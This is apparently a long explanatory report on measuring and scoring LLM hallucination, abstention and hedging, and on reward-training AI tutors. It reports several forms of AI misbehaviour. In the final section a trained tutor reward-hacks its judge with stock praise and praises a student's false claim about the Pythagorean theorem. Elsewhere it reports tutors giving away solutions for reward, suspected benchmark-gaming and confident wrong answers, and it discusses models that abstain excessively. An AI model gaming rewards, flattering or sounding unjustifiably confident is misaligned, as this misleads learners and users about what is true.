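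| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly 80% or more | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 50% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% |
| xAI | Grok 4, 64% | Grok 4.20, 17% | No figure |

The Astra figure is an upper limit. Astra's main score was 44 in September, and it was not among the three most accurate entries, the third of which got 65% right. At most 65% of its answers were therefore correct and at most about 21% were wrong, which gives a rate of no more than about 60%. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from the launch announcement, which describes its rate as more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku.

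Google's and xAI's results fit the prediction. xAI's rate had already dropped to 22% by March 2026, which The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reported as a record low. But GPT-5.5 ranked first on the Intelligence Index in April while abstaining less than GPT-5 had. Anthropic's rate fell and then rose. Fable and Opus are different lines of models, but Fable's line led the Anthropic models on accuracy.

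The comparison can't establish what caused any of these changes, for several reasons:

- The models differ in size, training data and reasoning settings as well as caution. Artificial Analysis also tested the Fable models with a fallback to another model.
- A model that knows more leaves a different set of questions unanswered. If those that remain are mostly ones with a tempting false answer, its hallucination rate can rise even if it is no less cautious.
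- The grader changed during version 4.0 and again in August 2026, and the questions changed in October. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the August update, which also changed three other tests, moved most models by less than a point on the whole index. It doesn't give the effect on hallucination rates alone.
- Companies had other reasons to reduce hallucination. OpenAI was already describing its work on confident errors in September 2025, two months before the benchmark appeared.
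- The start date is unclear. Developers could see the benchmark's scoring and 600 of its questions from November 2025, and some of the models released in early 2026 were probably already in training when the index changed.

There was also no comparison group, because the index ranks all four developers. A better test would compare similar models from companies that do and don't try to improve their index scores, but companies seldom disclose whether they try.

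Memorizing the 600 questions published in November 2025 can't explain the November 2026 scores, because version 1.1 left those questions out.

A penalty with this much weight isn't enough to make every leading model cautious, and models can be cautious without it. Claude 4.5 Haiku had its low rate before the benchmark was public. In June 2026, the rates in the arrowtsx.dev post ranged from 28% for GLM-5.2 to 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Artificial Analysis ranks both on the same index, so differences between developers have a large effect on the rate.

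### Longer conversations and cited sources

AA-Omniscience asks for short answers, which makes abstaining simple. In a longer answer, a model can get the main point right and invent a detail. *HalluHard* (February 2026) tests this with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so early mistakes can carry over into later replies. An automated judge then looks up the sources the tested model cited and reads them in full.

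The table gives the average hallucination rates reported in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 60% | About 30% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |

These rates measure whether claims in long answers are supported, so they aren't comparable with the AA-Omniscience rates, which measure errors on questions a model could have declined to answer.

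Search helped more with finding real sources than with reporting them accurately. On the research questions, the share of Claude Opus 4.5's references that failed the check fell from 38.6% to 7% with search. The rate of content errors, meaning claims that the cited source doesn't support, fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Missing knowledge explains the remaining errors less well, since the model could have read the source. It might have misread the page, relied on a summary or added details from memory.

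Larger models did better on this test. Without search, the rate was 79.5% for Claude Haiku, 65.6% for Sonnet and 60% for Opus. On AA-Omniscience in November 2025, however, Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of the Claude models, while Sonnet and Opus were both at 48%. Haiku was willing to decline short questions but evidently still made unsupported claims in long answers. A benchmark that rewards abstention on isolated facts may therefore miss much of the hallucination that users encounter.

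Longer reasoning generally reduced hallucination, but models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers with more claims, which gave them more chances to make a mistake. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary chat model. The Decoder suspects that developers of some open models with poor results optimized them for benchmark scores. That is possible, but *HalluHard* compares finished models and can't test that explanation.

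### Factuality in system cards

Developers also publish their own factuality results. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors. According to bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language news report, the system card states that individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but the number of factual errors in responses fell by only 3%.

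Both figures could be right if GPT-5.5 made more claims per response. A model that gets 4 of 15 claims wrong has a larger share of correct claims than one that gets 4 of 10 wrong, but both make the same number of errors. The report doesn't give the number of claims, so this is only a possible explanation.

OpenAI warns that these conversations are difficult cases and don't represent ordinary use. The figures also can't be turned into a penalized score, because they don't separate abstentions from answers. The SimpleQA results for GPT-5 did separate them, so readers could weigh its lower accuracy against its much lower error rate. A model can also become more accurate and still guess often. GPT-5.5 gained 14 points over GPT-5.4 on AA-Omniscience, but The Decoder attributes most of the gain to better recall and little to fewer hallucinations.

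### Everyday questions and a constant tone

In a British study, the Open Data Institute, a nonprofit research organization, tested chatbots with more than 22,000 prompts about government services such as benefits and taxes. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reported the results in February 2026. Many answers were correct, but the models attempted every query and rarely admitted that they didn't know something. One of them, Claude 4.5 Haiku, had readily abstained on AA-Omniscience, a test of obscure facts. Its behavior on that test was apparently a poor guide to how it would handle a question about benefits.

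Some of the errors could cause trouble. Llama 3.1 8B generated the false claim that adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. Someone who believed this could spend money on an unnecessary legal process.

The fact-checking charity Full Fact published the second study, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, in October 2026. Its team asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, then checked the answers by hand. The criteria included accuracy, consistency, and whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the main false claims associated with the more sensitive topics. The most common problems included outdated information and rules for one part of the UK presented as if they applied everywhere.

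TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, names the chatbots as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and gives several examples of their answers. On 15 September 2026, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly payment for asylum seekers as £8.86, which had changed to £9.95 in June 2025.

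Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, said the underlying problem was tone, because answers sounded equally confident whether they were right, out of date or about something that hadn't happened yet. If so, the wording didn't help users decide which answers to check. Players in the game that Zhou and colleagues ran made good decisions when hedges appeared only on wrong answers, so a constant tone leaves out a signal that people can use. The 22-question study is too small to show how common the problem is across all topics, and it didn't compare models with different training rewards.

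Some of the errors came from models whose answers changed from day to day, a warning sign that the wording didn't convey. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models said 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. Comparing two answers, as Kalai and colleagues did on SimpleQA, would catch some of these cases, but not an outdated payment rate that a model repeats every time. An error penalty wouldn't help there either if the model is confident that the old rate is still correct. The model would have to look up the current one.

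## Proposals to change how benchmarks are scored

To avoid rewarding guesses, AA-Omniscience subtracts a point for every wrong answer. Researchers have also proposed stating the penalty in the question, scoring the confidence a model reports, giving credit for accurate hedges, and running separate hallucination tests. These methods reward different behavior, so the choice between them affects which model ranks first.

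### The same answers under different rules

The worked example earlier used a test of 100 questions, with a 95% chance of a right answer on 60 of them and a 20% chance on the other 40. Suppose three systems have exactly this knowledge but use it differently:

- The guesser answers every question plainly and reports 95% confidence each time.
- The abstainer answers the 60 easier questions with 95% confidence and replies "I don't know" to the rest.
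- The hedger answers every question, but marks its answers to the 40 harder ones as guesses and reports 20% confidence in them.

| Scoring rule | Guesser | Abstainer | Hedger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65 | 57 | 65 |
| Fixed penalty of 1 for an error | 30 | 54 | 30 |
| Reported confidence | 33 | 54 | 56 |
| Half credit for hedged answers | 30 | 54 | 58 |
| Number of wrong answers (fewer is better) | 35 | 3 | 35 |

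With a fixed penalty, the abstainer leads by 24 points, and the hedger's warnings still count for nothing.

The third row uses the reward from Damani and colleagues, which subtracts a squared penalty for misplaced confidence. The hedger scores slightly higher because a guess with an accurate stated confidence of 20% scores a little more than an abstention. This rule favors models that always answer and report their confidence accurately.

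In the fourth row, a plain answer gets 1 point if right and loses 1 if wrong, while a hedged answer gets half a point if right and loses nothing if wrong. Hedging then scores better on average than answering plainly when the chance of being right is below two thirds. Hedging everything would score only 32.5 points, so a model has to hedge only the answers it is less likely to get right. However, a hedged guess can never lose points, so there is no reason to abstain. Taking off a tenth of a point for a wrong hedged answer would make abstaining the better choice when the chance of being right is below about 17%. These values are only an illustration. Kalai and colleagues would like benchmarks to handle phrases such as "I would guess", but they don't propose a scoring rule for them.

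A separate hallucination test would count errors, as in the last row, usually on its own set of questions. The hedger has 35 errors if hedged mistakes count and 3 if they don't. Like the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate, the error count means little without the accuracy score.

An open rubric doesn't fit in the table because the model is given the scoring rule and can change its answers. A hypothetical fourth system, the adapter, guesses on the 40 harder questions when errors aren't penalized and abstains on them otherwise. The guesser and the abstainer give the same answers whatever the rule.

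| Stated penalty | Guesser | Abstainer | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 57 | 65 |
| 1 | 30 | 54 | 54 |
| 3 | −40 | 48 | 48 |

Only the model that adjusts to the penalty ranks first or ties for first at every penalty. An open rubric with several penalties therefore rewards this adjustment, which a single fixed penalty can't measure.

### Why rescore the headline tests

Kalai and colleagues want to change the main benchmarks because even an ideal hallucination test would be one score among many. Suppose a leaderboard averages nine accuracy benchmarks and one hallucination test. If guessing raises each accuracy score by 2 points and lowers the hallucination score by 10, the average still rises by 0.8 points. Giving the hallucination test more weight would reverse this, as the Intelligence Index example showed, but someone has to choose that weight, and developers have to care about the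 combined score.

Rescoring existing benchmarks keeps the tests that developers already care about. An open-rubric version, which states the scoring rule in its instructions, still measures accuracy when there is no penalty for wrong answers. It also removes a cautious model's disadvantage, because the model can guess when the instructions call for it. GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini in this way.

Separate tests are still useful for problems that the main benchmarks don't cover. For example, HalluHard measures invented details in long answers, which rescoring GPQA would not reveal.

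Developers could also try to change pretraining so that it penalizes "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction. Santosh Vempala, who worked on both versions of the hallucination paper, told IBM that this might have undesirable side effects. Unlike changing a benchmark, changing the training objective risks making the model worse, because researchers don't fully understand why ordinary next-word training works so well.

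If a benchmark records errors and abstentions separately, its maintainers can apply a fixed penalty to old results without running any model again. An open rubric puts the penalty in the prompt, so each new penalty requires a new run. The SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues on four leading models cost $2,778.56. That is a small amount for a developer, but long agentic tasks would cost far more per question.

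### Penalties in human exams

Examiners have long had the same problem with guessing. On a multiple-choice question with *k* options, deducting 1/(*k* − 1) of a point for a wrong answer makes a blind guess worth nothing on average. With four options, the penalty is a third of a point, but a student who can rule out two options still gains a third of a point on average by guessing. Under this penalty, answering raises the expected score whenever confidence exceeds 1/*k*, or 25% here, far below the thresholds of 50% to 90% that Kalai and colleagues tested on models.

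In March 2014, College Board (2014) announced that the SAT, the American college entrance exam it runs, would stop deducting points for wrong answers, starting with the version due in spring 2016. It called the new scoring simpler and more transparent, and encouraged students to choose the best answer to every question. According to Education Week (2014), the aim was to remove some of the strategy from test-taking.

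The SAT adopted binary grading, the rule that Kalai and colleagues blame for hallucination. The rule is public, so students know that the exam doesn't penalize wrong guesses and can behave differently elsewhere. Kalai and colleagues worry that language models are never told the scoring rule and are always in "exam mode".

Much of the research on exam penalties concerns fairness to women. *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* describes an experiment with practice questions from SAT history tests. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers. When there was a penalty, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although they knew the material equally well and were just as confident. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. People who skipped questions scored significantly worse than others with the same knowledge.

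Coffman and Klinowski (2020) found in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap* that the gender gap in skipped questions shrank when Chile removed these penalties from its national college entrance exam. The gender gap in scores also narrowed, mainly among high-performing students and in mathematics, social science and chemistry.

Other studies found little or no harm from penalties for wrong answers. *Hit or Miss?* (Akyol, Key and Krishna, 2022) uses data from the Turkish university entrance exam to estimate that penalties make scores considerably more accurate by reducing guessing. Women and high-ability students were more averse to risk, but this had only a small effect on their scores. *Gender Differences in Academic Performance* reports an experiment with more than 500 economics students in Spain that randomly varied which questions carried a penalty. Women did better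 than men on questions with and without penalties, and their lead was larger on those with penalties.

These studies agree that a penalty changes who answers but disagree on how much that distorts the results. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods* cites a review that found 21 ways to score single-choice questions, and notes little evidence that penalties improve pass-or-fail decisions.

Some exams reward partial knowledge. In elimination testing, students cross out the options they know to be wrong. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* found that students left fewer questions blank than with ordinary penalties for wrong answers, though their average grade didn't rise. A comparable benchmark would give some credit for "sometime in autumn" when the reference answer is September 30.

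### Marking students on their certainty

Certainty-based marking is the closest human equivalent to scoring a model's reported confidence. Students choose a certainty level for each answer, and the level sets both the reward for a correct answer and the penalty for a wrong one. *Using certainty-based marking*, a guide for teachers who use the Moodle learning platform, lists the marks for each level.

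| Certainty level | Points if right | Points if wrong | Best choice when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Below 67% |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | Above 80% |

The thresholds follow from the expected scores. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* at level 1, 4*p* − 2 at level 2 and 9*p* − 6 at level 3. Level 2 therefore scores better than level 1 when *p* is above two thirds, and level 3 scores better than level 2 when *p* is above 80%. If the guesser from the earlier example chose level 3 every time, it would score −15. The abstainer would score 153, and the hedger would score 161 if it chose level 1 for its guesses.

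University College London used the scheme in 17 medical exams, each with 250 to 300 true-or-false questions and more than 300 students. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) compared the scheme's scores with a simple count of correct answers. Reliability, which measures how consistently the questions reflect a student's ability, was 88.7% with the simple count and 92.4% with the scheme. By the standard formula relating reliability to test length, an exam scored by the simple count would need about 55% more questions to reach 92.4%.

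When scores on half the questions took students' certainty into account, they also predicted slightly better how many of the other half the students would answer correctly. The improvement was largest for the bottom third of each class, where pass-or-fail decisions are hardest. Gardner-Medwin, on whose work Moodle based its version, had raised the marks of students who misjudged their certainty, so the analysis shows less about the effect of an unadjusted penalty.

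Students seem to accept certainty-based marking. In Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj's *The Reliability and Medical Students’ Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking* (2022), 78% of students considered it fair and 94% useful, though they would need more practice before using it in graded exams. There is less evidence that it helps them learn. In *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation* (2019), Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues found no improvement in final exam scores.

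### From students to language models

The calculation of when to answer is the same for a student and a model, but the fairness problem is different. An examiner wants to measure knowledge, so a student's attitude to risk is a nuisance. Users of a language model also need to know how willing it is to guess. Combining knowledge and willingness to guess in one score is still confusing, which a benchmark can avoid by also publishing the shares of correct answers, errors and abstentions.

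Under negative marking, a student's previous score can also affect the incentive to guess. *A test taker's gamble* reports that a very low score encourages risk-taking, while a borderline pass encourages caution. A developer just behind a rival might similarly want to gamble, but luck has little effect on the overall score in a long benchmark. If a model made 1,000 extra guesses on SimpleQA, each with a 50% chance of being right and a penalty of 1 for being wrong, its expected gain would be zero. Its total score would typically vary by about 32 points, or 0.7 points per 100 questions.

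Experience with the scoring rule may matter more. The London students had practiced certainty-based marking in self-assessments and earlier tests, and they were more often underconfident than overconfident. About 18% of their papers needed a correction of more than 2% for underconfidence, compared with 3.1% for overconfidence. By contrast, the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested were strongly overconfident at high penalties. Training models on such rules might help, but they might learn only to recognize the format.

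### Realistic prompts and the right penalty

Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are more realistic, since users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. They defend open rubrics by arguing that a score should reward behavior that is clearly desirable. If the question doesn't mention a penalty, a model can lose points for assuming a different penalty from the one the benchmark's designers chose.

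Kalai and colleagues also suggest closed-rubric tests, which don't state the penalties, so the model has to judge the stakes from the context. Such tests would be closer to ordinary use, but the designers would need to assign a number to each harm, which Kalai and colleagues admit is difficult. Until someone tests the same models on both kinds of question, doing well when penalties are stated is weak evidence that a model will judge well when they aren't.

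No single penalty for wrong answers is right for every use. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify how much better each is, so penalties of 0.1 and 100 would both fit. With a one-point penalty, answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. Kalai and colleagues consider that threshold wrong for some purposes, though arguably better than the current threshold of zero. In a December 2025 talk on the OpenAI preprint, Vempala proposed setting the penalty to match a target confidence that varies with the context.

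A simpler solution is to publish the share of questions each model answers correctly and the share it answers wrongly. Readers can then apply their own penalty for wrong answers, so a hospital and the developer of a trivia app could rank the same models differently. This calculation assumes that a model would give the same answers whatever the penalty. It can't replace an open rubric, which states the penalty in the prompt, for a model that would adjust its answers.

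### Abstaining too much, or only on tests

Kate Soule, who works on IBM's Granite models, warns that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything isn't very useful. An error penalty doesn't reward such a model. It would score 0, and could gain points by answering any question on which its confidence was high enough. Evaluators can also check for excessive caution by testing with no penalty and telling the model to guess, since declining to answer then lowers its score.

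The greater danger is in training, where a correct scoring rule doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the best strategy. The puzzle model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a penalty of 20 for wrong answers stopped answering, even though it could have scored higher by trying.

A model could also learn to answer cautiously only when the prompt includes a rubric. The versions of OLMo 3 that Moon trained to follow thresholds lost nearly all their caution when the prompt included a request for a short reply. Benchmark maintainers could detect this by using several wordings, adding ordinary requests such as a word limit, and leaving the rubric out of some questions. Developers could train on those variations too, so the maintainers would need to keep some private.

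### Recognizing an abstention

A heavily hedged reply can be read as either an answer or an abstention. If a grader marks such a reply correct when it is right but treats it as an abstention when it is wrong, the model can guess without risking the penalty for wrong answers, however large it is. To prevent this, the grader should decide whether the reply is an attempt before seeing the reference answer.

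Occasional random grading mistakes do less harm. With a penalty of 3, a grader that misread one in ten errors as an abstention would lower the average penalty for an error to 2.7 and the threshold from 75% to 73%. Requiring a fixed phrase such as "I abstain" would remove most of the ambiguity. However, Moon found that a similar instruction greatly increased abstention, so the result would depend partly on the format.

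Hedges are even harder to score, because a benchmark that gave credit for them would first have to assign a probability to each phrase. The Moodle guide uses numbered levels of certainty because "sure" and "very sure" mean different things to different people.

### Computing cost and users who want an answer

Estimating uncertainty can take a lot of computation. When Kalai and colleagues tested their two-answer check on Gemini 3 Pro with ordinary SimpleQA questions, it used about 20 extra model calls and lost about one correct answer for every two errors it prevented. That would be worthwhile for a question about a drug interaction but wasteful for small talk.

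This objection applies to repeated sampling, not to the scoring reforms. A model trained to abstain, like those of Wei and colleagues, can do so in a single reply. A developer can also limit the extra computation to questions where a mistake would be serious.

Commercial pressure may be a harder obstacle. Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?* quotes a critic's prediction that people who are used to confident answers "would likely abandon such systems rapidly". Erik Velldal, a Norwegian language technology researcher, partly disagrees. He thinks people want clear answers, but not wrong ones, and would himself prefer a model to answer "I don't know" when it has no reliable answer. He also warns that a model that too often declines to answer wouldn't be very useful.

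Both are opinions about how people would behave. A developer could settle the matter by giving a more cautious model to a random group of users and comparing their retention with that of other users. The effect would depend on how often the model declined ordinary requests, and it may decline them much less often than questions on a difficult benchmark. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions. If one request in 20 were as obscure as those and the model answered all the others, it would decline only 2.6% of requests. Hedging an answer or reporting a confidence percentage with it would reduce the problem further, because the user would still get an answer.

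### Which reforms are in use

By late 2026, the fixed penalty was the most clearly adopted of these proposals. Artificial Analysis uses one in AA-Omniscience and counts the hallucination rate in its Intelligence Index. Among developers, Anthropic has reported a "net score" that adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, which Kalai and colleagues cite from the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. This doesn't show that Anthropic used the score to choose between versions of the model.

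Other developers have made smaller changes. OpenAI listed errors and abstentions separately for GPT-5, which lets readers penalize errors themselves. Google still used SimpleQA accuracy as a headline result when it announced Gemini 3 in 2025. Published results for Humanity's Last Exam include calibration error, but accuracy remains the main score.

Open rubrics are still used mostly in research. Kalai and colleagues released code for their SimpleQA version, and Moon, as well as Terven and colleagues, also stated thresholds in their experiments, but none of the leaderboards discussed above ranks models across several stated penalties. Credit for accurate hedges is further from use. The graders for SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience have no separate category for hedged answers, so a model gets no credit on either benchmark for correctly marking its doubtful answers.

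## Training models to tutor rather than answer

Benchmarks that penalize errors can make a model abstain more often, but they still give a correct answer the highest score. A student doing homework may learn more from a reply that leaves the answer out.

Suppose a student solving 3(*x* + 2) = 18 writes 3*x* + 2 = 18 and gets *x* = 16/3, having multiplied the *x* by 3 but not the 2. A model trained to answer would write out the whole solution, ending with *x* = 4. A tutor would find the faulty line and ask what the 3 in front of the bracket multiplies. Binary grading gives the full solution 1 point and the tutor's question 0, the same as "I don't know", because the tutor's question contains no final answer.

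Preference training can also discourage models from asking a tutor's questions. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) argue in *The Assistance Dilemma* that this training usually rewards one reply at a time, so it penalizes a question that becomes useful only several turns later. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven used the title's term in 2007 for the problem of deciding how much to help a student, who struggles with too little help but learns nothing if the tutor does the work.

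Good tutoring can include giving the answer. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova and Kochmar, 2026), four annotators compared replies to students' math mistakes, then agreed on a ranking of six qualities. Factual correctness came first, followed by finding the mistake and guiding the student step by step. Withholding the final answer came fifth, and the annotators preferred a reply with the solution when hints had already failed. They had degrees in computer science or language processing, so experienced teachers might rank the qualities differently.

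### Errors that a student can't check

Factual correctness is especially important in tutoring because a student who could spot a false rule of algebra probably wouldn't need to ask about it. The error penalty *L* should therefore be high. At a penalty of 9, a tutor should say which line of a student's work is wrong only if it is more than 90% sure.

A tutor can mislead a student by rejecting a correct step or by approving a wrong one. If a student rewrites 3(*x* + 2) = 18 as 3*x* + 2 = 18 and the tutor replies "Great start!", the student may make the same mistake in every later equation with brackets. Even a tutor that doesn't claim certainty can mislead, since readers in Zhou and colleagues' study trusted plain statements about as much as emphatic ones.

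When a tutor is unsure, it can ask the student to explain how they got from one line to the next. This question contains no claim that could be wrong, and the student's reply helps the tutor find the mistake. A short-answer benchmark would count the question as an abstention.

### Rewarding a simulated student's success

Training a tutor by trial and error takes thousands of conversations, so researchers usually replace the student with another language model. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B as the tutor and used Llama 3.1 8B as the student. They chose 10,000 math problems that the student model solved in 1% to 60% of its attempts.

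For each problem, the two models held eight separate conversations of up to 16 turns. The student model then tried the problem several times with the conversation still in view. An automated judge checked whether the tutor had given away the answer and whether its guidance was helpful, with two verdicts on each point. The reward for the whole conversation was

*r*<sub>sol</sub> + (*r*<sub>ped</sub> − 1) × *λ*

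Here *r*<sub>sol</sub> is the share of the student's attempts that were correct. The teaching term, *r*<sub>ped</sub>, is 1 if all the verdicts are favorable and 0 otherwise, so the tutor loses *λ* points for bad teaching.

Suppose the student is right 90% of the time after the tutor gives the solution and 60% of the time after good hints. When *λ* is 0, giving the solution earns 0.9 and hinting earns 0.6. They earn the same when *λ* is 0.3. When *λ* is 0.75, giving the solution earns 0.15 and hinting still earns 0.6.

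The table shows results on 500 new problems. The teaching score comes from a separate model that rates tutors' replies and was not used in training.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| Trained with *λ* = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| Trained with *λ* = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% | 2.7 |
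| Trained with *λ* = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| Trained with *λ* = 1 | 24.7 points | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| Trained with *λ* = 1.25 | 29.1 points | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| Trained with *λ* = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 points | 0.9% | 6.8 |

Rewarding only the student's success tripled the share of conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution. Adding a penalty of 0.75 for giving it away reduced that share to about one in ten and kept most of the rise in the student's success rate. The tutor gave away more solutions with a penalty of 1 than with 0.75, so small differences between settings may be noise.

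LearnLM, Google's model for education, almost never gave away the solution and had the highest teaching score, but the student model it taught improved by only 4.3 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM may hold back too much when a student needs direct help. They found a similar pattern when they trained their own tutor without rewarding it for the student's success. That tutor gave away only 3.4% of solutions, and the student's success rate rose by 7.6 points.

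When the penalty was low, the trained tutor also took shortcuts, such as reducing the last step to "2+3=?" and leaving the student to fill in the sum. A larger problem is that the student model can see the tutor's words while it takes the test, so it can succeed by copying. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that real learning would show up in a later test on different problems.

### Testing the student on a different problem

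Macina and colleagues changed the test so that copying no longer helps. Their method, called Eduardo, has three conditions:

- **A new problem.** The tutor helps with one problem, and the student model then attempts a variant that needs the same method. After a conversation about 3(*x* + 2) = 18, the test might be 5(*x* + 3) = 40.
- **Only the student's own words.** During the test, the program replaces everything the tutor wrote with a placeholder. If the tutor gave the whole solution and the student replied only "OK", the student has nothing useful to look back at.
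- **A cost for telling.** An automated judge applies two pass-or-fail checks. The tutor fails if it makes a false claim or confirms a student's error, and also if it gives away the solution or leaves only a trivial step.

A conversation that fails either check receives a fixed penalty, however much the student improved. Otherwise, the reward depends on the student model's success rate on the new problem before the conversation (*b*) and after it (*a*). When the rate rises, the gain is

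(*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved. A rise from 40% to 55% gives a gain of 0.25, and so does a rise from 80% to 85%. The reward also shrinks when the tutor's replies or hidden reasoning run too long.

Macina and colleagues found that testing the student on a new problem, with the tutor's words hidden, was not enough to stop a tutor from giving away solutions. A tutor trained without the two checks still did so in 61% of test conversations, compared with 31% for one trained with them. The simulated gain was almost the same, at 0.23 without the checks and 0.25 with them. With this test alone, giving away the solution neither raised nor lowered the reward, so training didn't discourage it.

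The team used the same method on four models. For the last column, a separate scoring model compared each tutor's reply with a human teacher's reply at the same point in 500 recorded conversations.

| Model size | Simulated gain, before → after training | Gave away the solution | Rated above the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.10 → 0.25 | 17% → 31% | 30% → 78% |
| 9 billion | 0.22 → 0.25 | 23% → 25% | 38% → 82% |
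| 14 billion | 0.19 → 0.21 | 98% → 32% | 70% → 71% |
| 27 billion | 0.22 → 0.29 | 9% → 9% | 82% → 89% |

The first two figures for the three smaller models before training are unreliable, because many of their conversations broke off early or contained empty replies. The untrained 4B model, for example, sent empty replies 70% of the time, so it could rarely give away the answer. The 27B comparison is more reliable and shows a moderate improvement. But on a second set of recorded conversations, the share of 27B replies rated above the teacher's fell from 84% to 82%.

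The simulated gain also doesn't separate good tutors from bad ones very well. TutorRL-7B, a tutor trained with the earlier method, gave away the solution in 83% of these conversations and still had a gain of 0.13. The student model apparently improves a good deal just from its own attempts. TutorRL's 83% is also far above the rates in the table for *λ*, though the two studies used different judges and conversation setups. A tutor's rate of giving away answers is therefore hard to interpret without the details of the test.

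The 27B model's style changed more than its simulated gain did. Explanations fell from 19% to 4% of its teaching moves, as expected, since the two checks penalize them. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9% to 22%, although no part of the reward specified them. The model also stopped asking students to work independently. The reward covers only one problem, so it gives no credit for letting the student work alone later.

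*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead scores eight aspects of tutoring, including accuracy, guidance, emotional support and withholding the answer. Its simulated student has an adjustable record of which skills it has mastered, along with traits such as attention and perseverance. If the conversation ends before the student finishes the problem, all eight scores become zero, so a tutor can't earn a reward by endlessly refusing to help.

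Chang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way. Its score for not giving away answers rose from 41.1 to 76.5 out of 100, and its accuracy score rose from 85.7 to 88.6. Because of its eight scores, *PEARL* depends less on the student model's test results than Eduardo does, but more on whether an automated judge recognizes good teaching.

### Lost accuracy

Training on tutoring conversations can make a model worse at the subject it teaches, most clearly when it learns from the student's side of the conversation. *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model* (2024) describes training the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna to write like a student, including the student's misconceptions. The model's accuracy fell from 53.24% to 40.61%.

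The experiment also trained versions on the tutor's side of the conversations, and the comparison linked the large drop in accuracy to imitating students. Adding special markers, which the paper calls hallucination tokens, to the training data recovered much, but not all, of the lost accuracy. Developers who train one model to both teach and simulate students therefore risk making it less accurate, which they can avoid by using a separate model as the student.

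Imitating tutors can also reduce accuracy. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B to imitate conversations their judges had approved, and trained another with a stricter version of their reward. The table compares both copies with the original.

| Training | School math (GSM8K) | Competition math (MATH-500) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 75.4% | 77.9% |
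| Imitation of approved conversations | 79.5% | 66.0% | 79.3% |
| Tutoring reward | 86.1% | 73.6% | 77.3% |

The imitation copy lost 7 to 9 points on mathematics, while the copy trained with a reward lost less than 2. This supports the team's claim that reinforcement learning preserves a model's abilities better. But some reward-trained versions lost more on the problem-solving part of a separate tutoring benchmark, where accuracy fell from 87% to 79% with *λ* at 0.75 and to 83% with *λ* at 1.25. Macina and colleagues report no such loss for their 27B model on the same benchmark.

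A tutor that gets the mathematics wrong can't reliably find a student's mistake, even if it asks excellent questions. Developers therefore need to test subject knowledge and teaching separately.

### Stock phrases and praise for mistakes

Rewarding a model for good teaching can also produce an exaggerated imitation of a teacher. An appendix to *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (Tio, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) describes training Qwen2.5-7B with an automated judge that gave 1 point for each of five qualities. These included stimulating curiosity and adapting to the learner, but not factual correctness.

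The trained model began almost every turn with a phrase such as "That's great to hear! You mentioned that you're...". Tio and colleagues call this reward hacking and consider the model unsuitable for students. The judge may have counted repeating the student's words as adapting to the learner.

Praise is harmful when the student is wrong. In one conversation, the simulated student claimed that the Pythagorean theorem gives the perimeter of any triangle from two of its sides. The theorem works only for right triangles. The trained model replied "That's a great insight!", repeated the claim and asked whether the theorem applied to right triangles specifically. The question could help the student find the mistake, but the model had already praised the false claim.

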